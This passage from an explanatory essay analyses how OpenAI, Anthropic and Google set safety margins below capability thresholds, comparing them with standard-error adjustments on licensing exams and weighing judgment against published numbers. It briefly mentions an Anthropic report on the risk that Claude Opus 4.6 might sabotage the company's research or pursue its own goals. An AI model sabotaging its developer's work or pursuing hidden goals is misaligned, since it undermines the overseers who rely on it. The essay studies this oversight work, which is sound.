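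How far a "cannot rule out" rule lowers a trigger depends on how sure the developer wants to be. If all true success rates are equally likely, a developer that wants to be 84% sure that a model's true success rate on the invented test is below 50% can clear the model only if it scores 45% or less. For 98% confidence, the model has to score 40% or less. These cutoffs are one and two standard errors below 50%, so the rule can have the same effect as shifting a licensing exam's pass mark if the developer specifies a confidence level, which OpenAI's framework does not do.

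OpenAI also treats the result of a one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better tools and techniques. This is sensible, but it makes ruling out a capability harder. If a score of 30% is only a lower bound, the true figure could be 35% or 60%. The developer has to estimate how much more ability other people could bring out and set a margin large enough to cover it.

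OpenAI sets some scores in advance as signs that a model may have reached a threshold. It then considers other evidence, such as tests by human experts, and makes what it calls "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

### Anthropic's sixfold buffer

Until October 2024, Anthropic's policy called for a sixfold buffer in effective compute between the models the company tested and the level of concern, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Effective compute combines the computing power used to train a model with improvements in training efficiency.

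A buffer of this kind mainly covers growth between tests. Suppose a developer reassesses its models each time effective compute has grown fourfold, an interval that Anthropic's October 2024 policy used. If a model is just below the trigger, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next assessment and would still need to grow by another 50% to reach the level of concern.

How long this buffer lasts depends on the pace of progress. In an example in Anthropic's policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year. At that rate, sixfold growth takes nearly ten months. If progress became twice as fast, it would take less than five, and the company would have half as long to prepare its safeguards.

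Anthropic dropped the number because it thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Anthropic (2026) still includes the company's admission from that time that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and had relied instead on observations and rough predictions. The company thought this posed minimal risk while capabilities improved smoothly, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

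### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

After October 2024, under version 2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model could keep the company's weaker safeguards, called ASL-2, only if Anthropic made a positive argument that its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from each threshold. If Anthropic decided that a model needed the stronger ASL-3 safeguards, it had to check that those safeguards were enough.

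In May 2025 Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model could give people with basic technical training serious help with chemical or biological weapons. It had not concluded that the model could do this. The safeguards included programs that screen the model's conversations and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic could still release the model with these in place, so a false alarm did much less harm than it would have under a rule that required the company to hold the model back.

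Anthropic faced similar doubt in February 2026, when it assessed whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It decided that the model had not, but said that confidently ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk that the model would sabotage the company's work. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to produce a similar document explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

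Anthropic treated Opus 4 as over one threshold because it was unsure whether the model had crossed it, but counted Opus 4.6 as below another and took a precaution anyway. The practical difference may have been small, because the sabotage report met much of what the threshold required. But nobody outside the company could have predicted how much doubt would lead to which response.

### Acting on expected progress

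Anthropic acted on a forecast in November 2026, when it decided that it had met its current threshold for AI-accelerated research. The company worries about such acceleration because dangerous capabilities could develop very quickly as a result. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI causes a dramatic acceleration of progress.

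Under the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. It must also be plausible that much of the increase comes from automated research. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

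*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reported an outside estimate, released on November 5, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI.

That is close to the number in the policy, but the two measure different things. If AI was already speeding up research a year earlier, the increase relative to a period without such help would be more than twofold. But models may be improving faster on well-specified tasks than on work in general, and the threshold covers overall capabilities. Both problems are larger than the random error in a test score, and neither has a standard error that METR or Anthropic could subtract.

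Five days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In an earlier version of the filing, the company had said only that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. The day before the new filing, Anthropic reported that its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns where the company expects its research to go.

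Acting on a forecast resembles lowering the trigger, because the company acts before the observed rate reaches the threshold. Suppose progress is 1.6 times the normal rate and Anthropic expects that figure to rise by 0.1 a month. If it acts on the rate it expects in four months, it declares a threshold of 2.0 met at an observed 1.6. If it looked only two months ahead, it would wait until the figure was 1.8. The size of the shift depends on how far ahead the company looks and how fast it expects progress to accelerate, and the policy specifies neither.

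Anthropic's policy would not count the threshold as met if the company observed a doubling but did not expect the trend to lead to even greater acceleration. Google defines its level for accelerated research as AI progress that has already become substantially faster because of a model's help. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, although AI was automating some parts of it. Google could still act early through its alert threshold, so the two policies may differ less in practice than in wording.

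Anthropic also changed the definition of its threshold twice in 2026. In April it specified that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough, because this does not necessarily double the rate of progress. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if AI had made that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Both changes ruled out a reading under which Anthropic might have met the threshold sooner. Anthropic made the July change because it wanted to detect progress that feeds on itself, and a steady rate is weak evidence of that. Changing the definition, even for good reasons, can matter more than the margin below the threshold, much as a licensing panel can change the result by describing a more capable candidate.

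### What happens when the trigger is reached

An early trigger protects people only if the developer acts on it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes how Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

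Under the July version, Anthropic commits to delaying development only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a significant lead over its competitors and lacks a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may also choose to pause in other cases. Reaching the research threshold commits it to some further work on security and monitoring, but not to a general pause.

Anthropic must obtain an outside review if it heavily redacts a risk report that covers a model over the research threshold. But in November the company based its decision on expected progress and considered its newest released model to be below the threshold. The policy's wording leaves it unclear whether a decision based on a forecast would require a review.

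### Comparison with a licensing shift

A licensing board that adds or subtracts one SEM uses a number that it can calculate from candidates' scores, although California's bar examiners showed that a board can get the calculation wrong. The AI margins cover more kinds of error but are much less specific:

| Margin | Size stated in advance | What it allows for | Who sets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SEM on a licensing exam | Yes, if the board has a fixed policy | Random error in candidates' scores | Licensing body |
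| EU Code's safety margin | No | Growth, faulty assessments and failed safeguards | Developer, which reports it to the AI Office |
| Google's alert thresholds | No | Growth before the next full assessment | Google |
| OpenAI's "cannot rule out" rule | No | Doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's buffer until October 2024 | Yes, sixfold | Growth in effective compute | Anthropic |
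| Anthropic's "observe or expect" rule | No, only the threshold of double the normal rate | Expected progress | Anthropic |

The last column shows the biggest difference. A licensing body may have its own interests, but it is not the candidate. An AI developer usually designs the tests, runs them, sets the margin and earns money from the model if the model passes. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate.

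Outside evaluators reduce this problem but do not yet remove it. According to Chan and Huamani, METR had about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and does not accept payment for its work. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check how METR chose between them.

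Anthropic's announcement is limited evidence that a developer will act early when doing so is costly. The company was about to sell shares to the public, so it had a legal reason to disclose a possible risk, and investors may have welcomed the news that its research was speeding up. Delaying a profitable model because of a forecast would be stronger evidence.

### Judgment or fixed numbers

Developers have reasonable arguments for relying on judgment. When Anthropic gave up tests that its board had approved in advance, it said predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger required. Its best tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. A licensing exam can keep much the same content for years, but a test of AI capabilities may become too easy within months, and the margin calculated for it may not suit its replacement. Google likewise says its assessments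 will often involve some subjective analysis because the science is still developing.

Judgment can also be more cautious than a formula. A rule based only on test scores would not have allowed for the extra ability users may bring out later, and Anthropic could not have acted in November on observed results alone.

The main objection to relying on judgment is that outsiders cannot check it as they can check a number. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on Google's policy, welcomes several of the April 2026 changes but criticises Google for still relying on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic acknowledges in its own policy that developers may have very different views of what counts as a good risk assessment.

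A published number also makes it harder for a developer to raise its trigger quietly after seeing a score. The developer can still argue that the test was faulty, but it has to do so openly.

Anthropic could not reliably measure the sixfold buffer, which supports the view that a developer can promise more precision than the science allows. But because the policy contained a number, the company could identify and disclose that some of its tests had not been designed to meet it. If a developer promised only an "appropriate" margin, both the developer and outsiders would find such a failure much harder to recognise.
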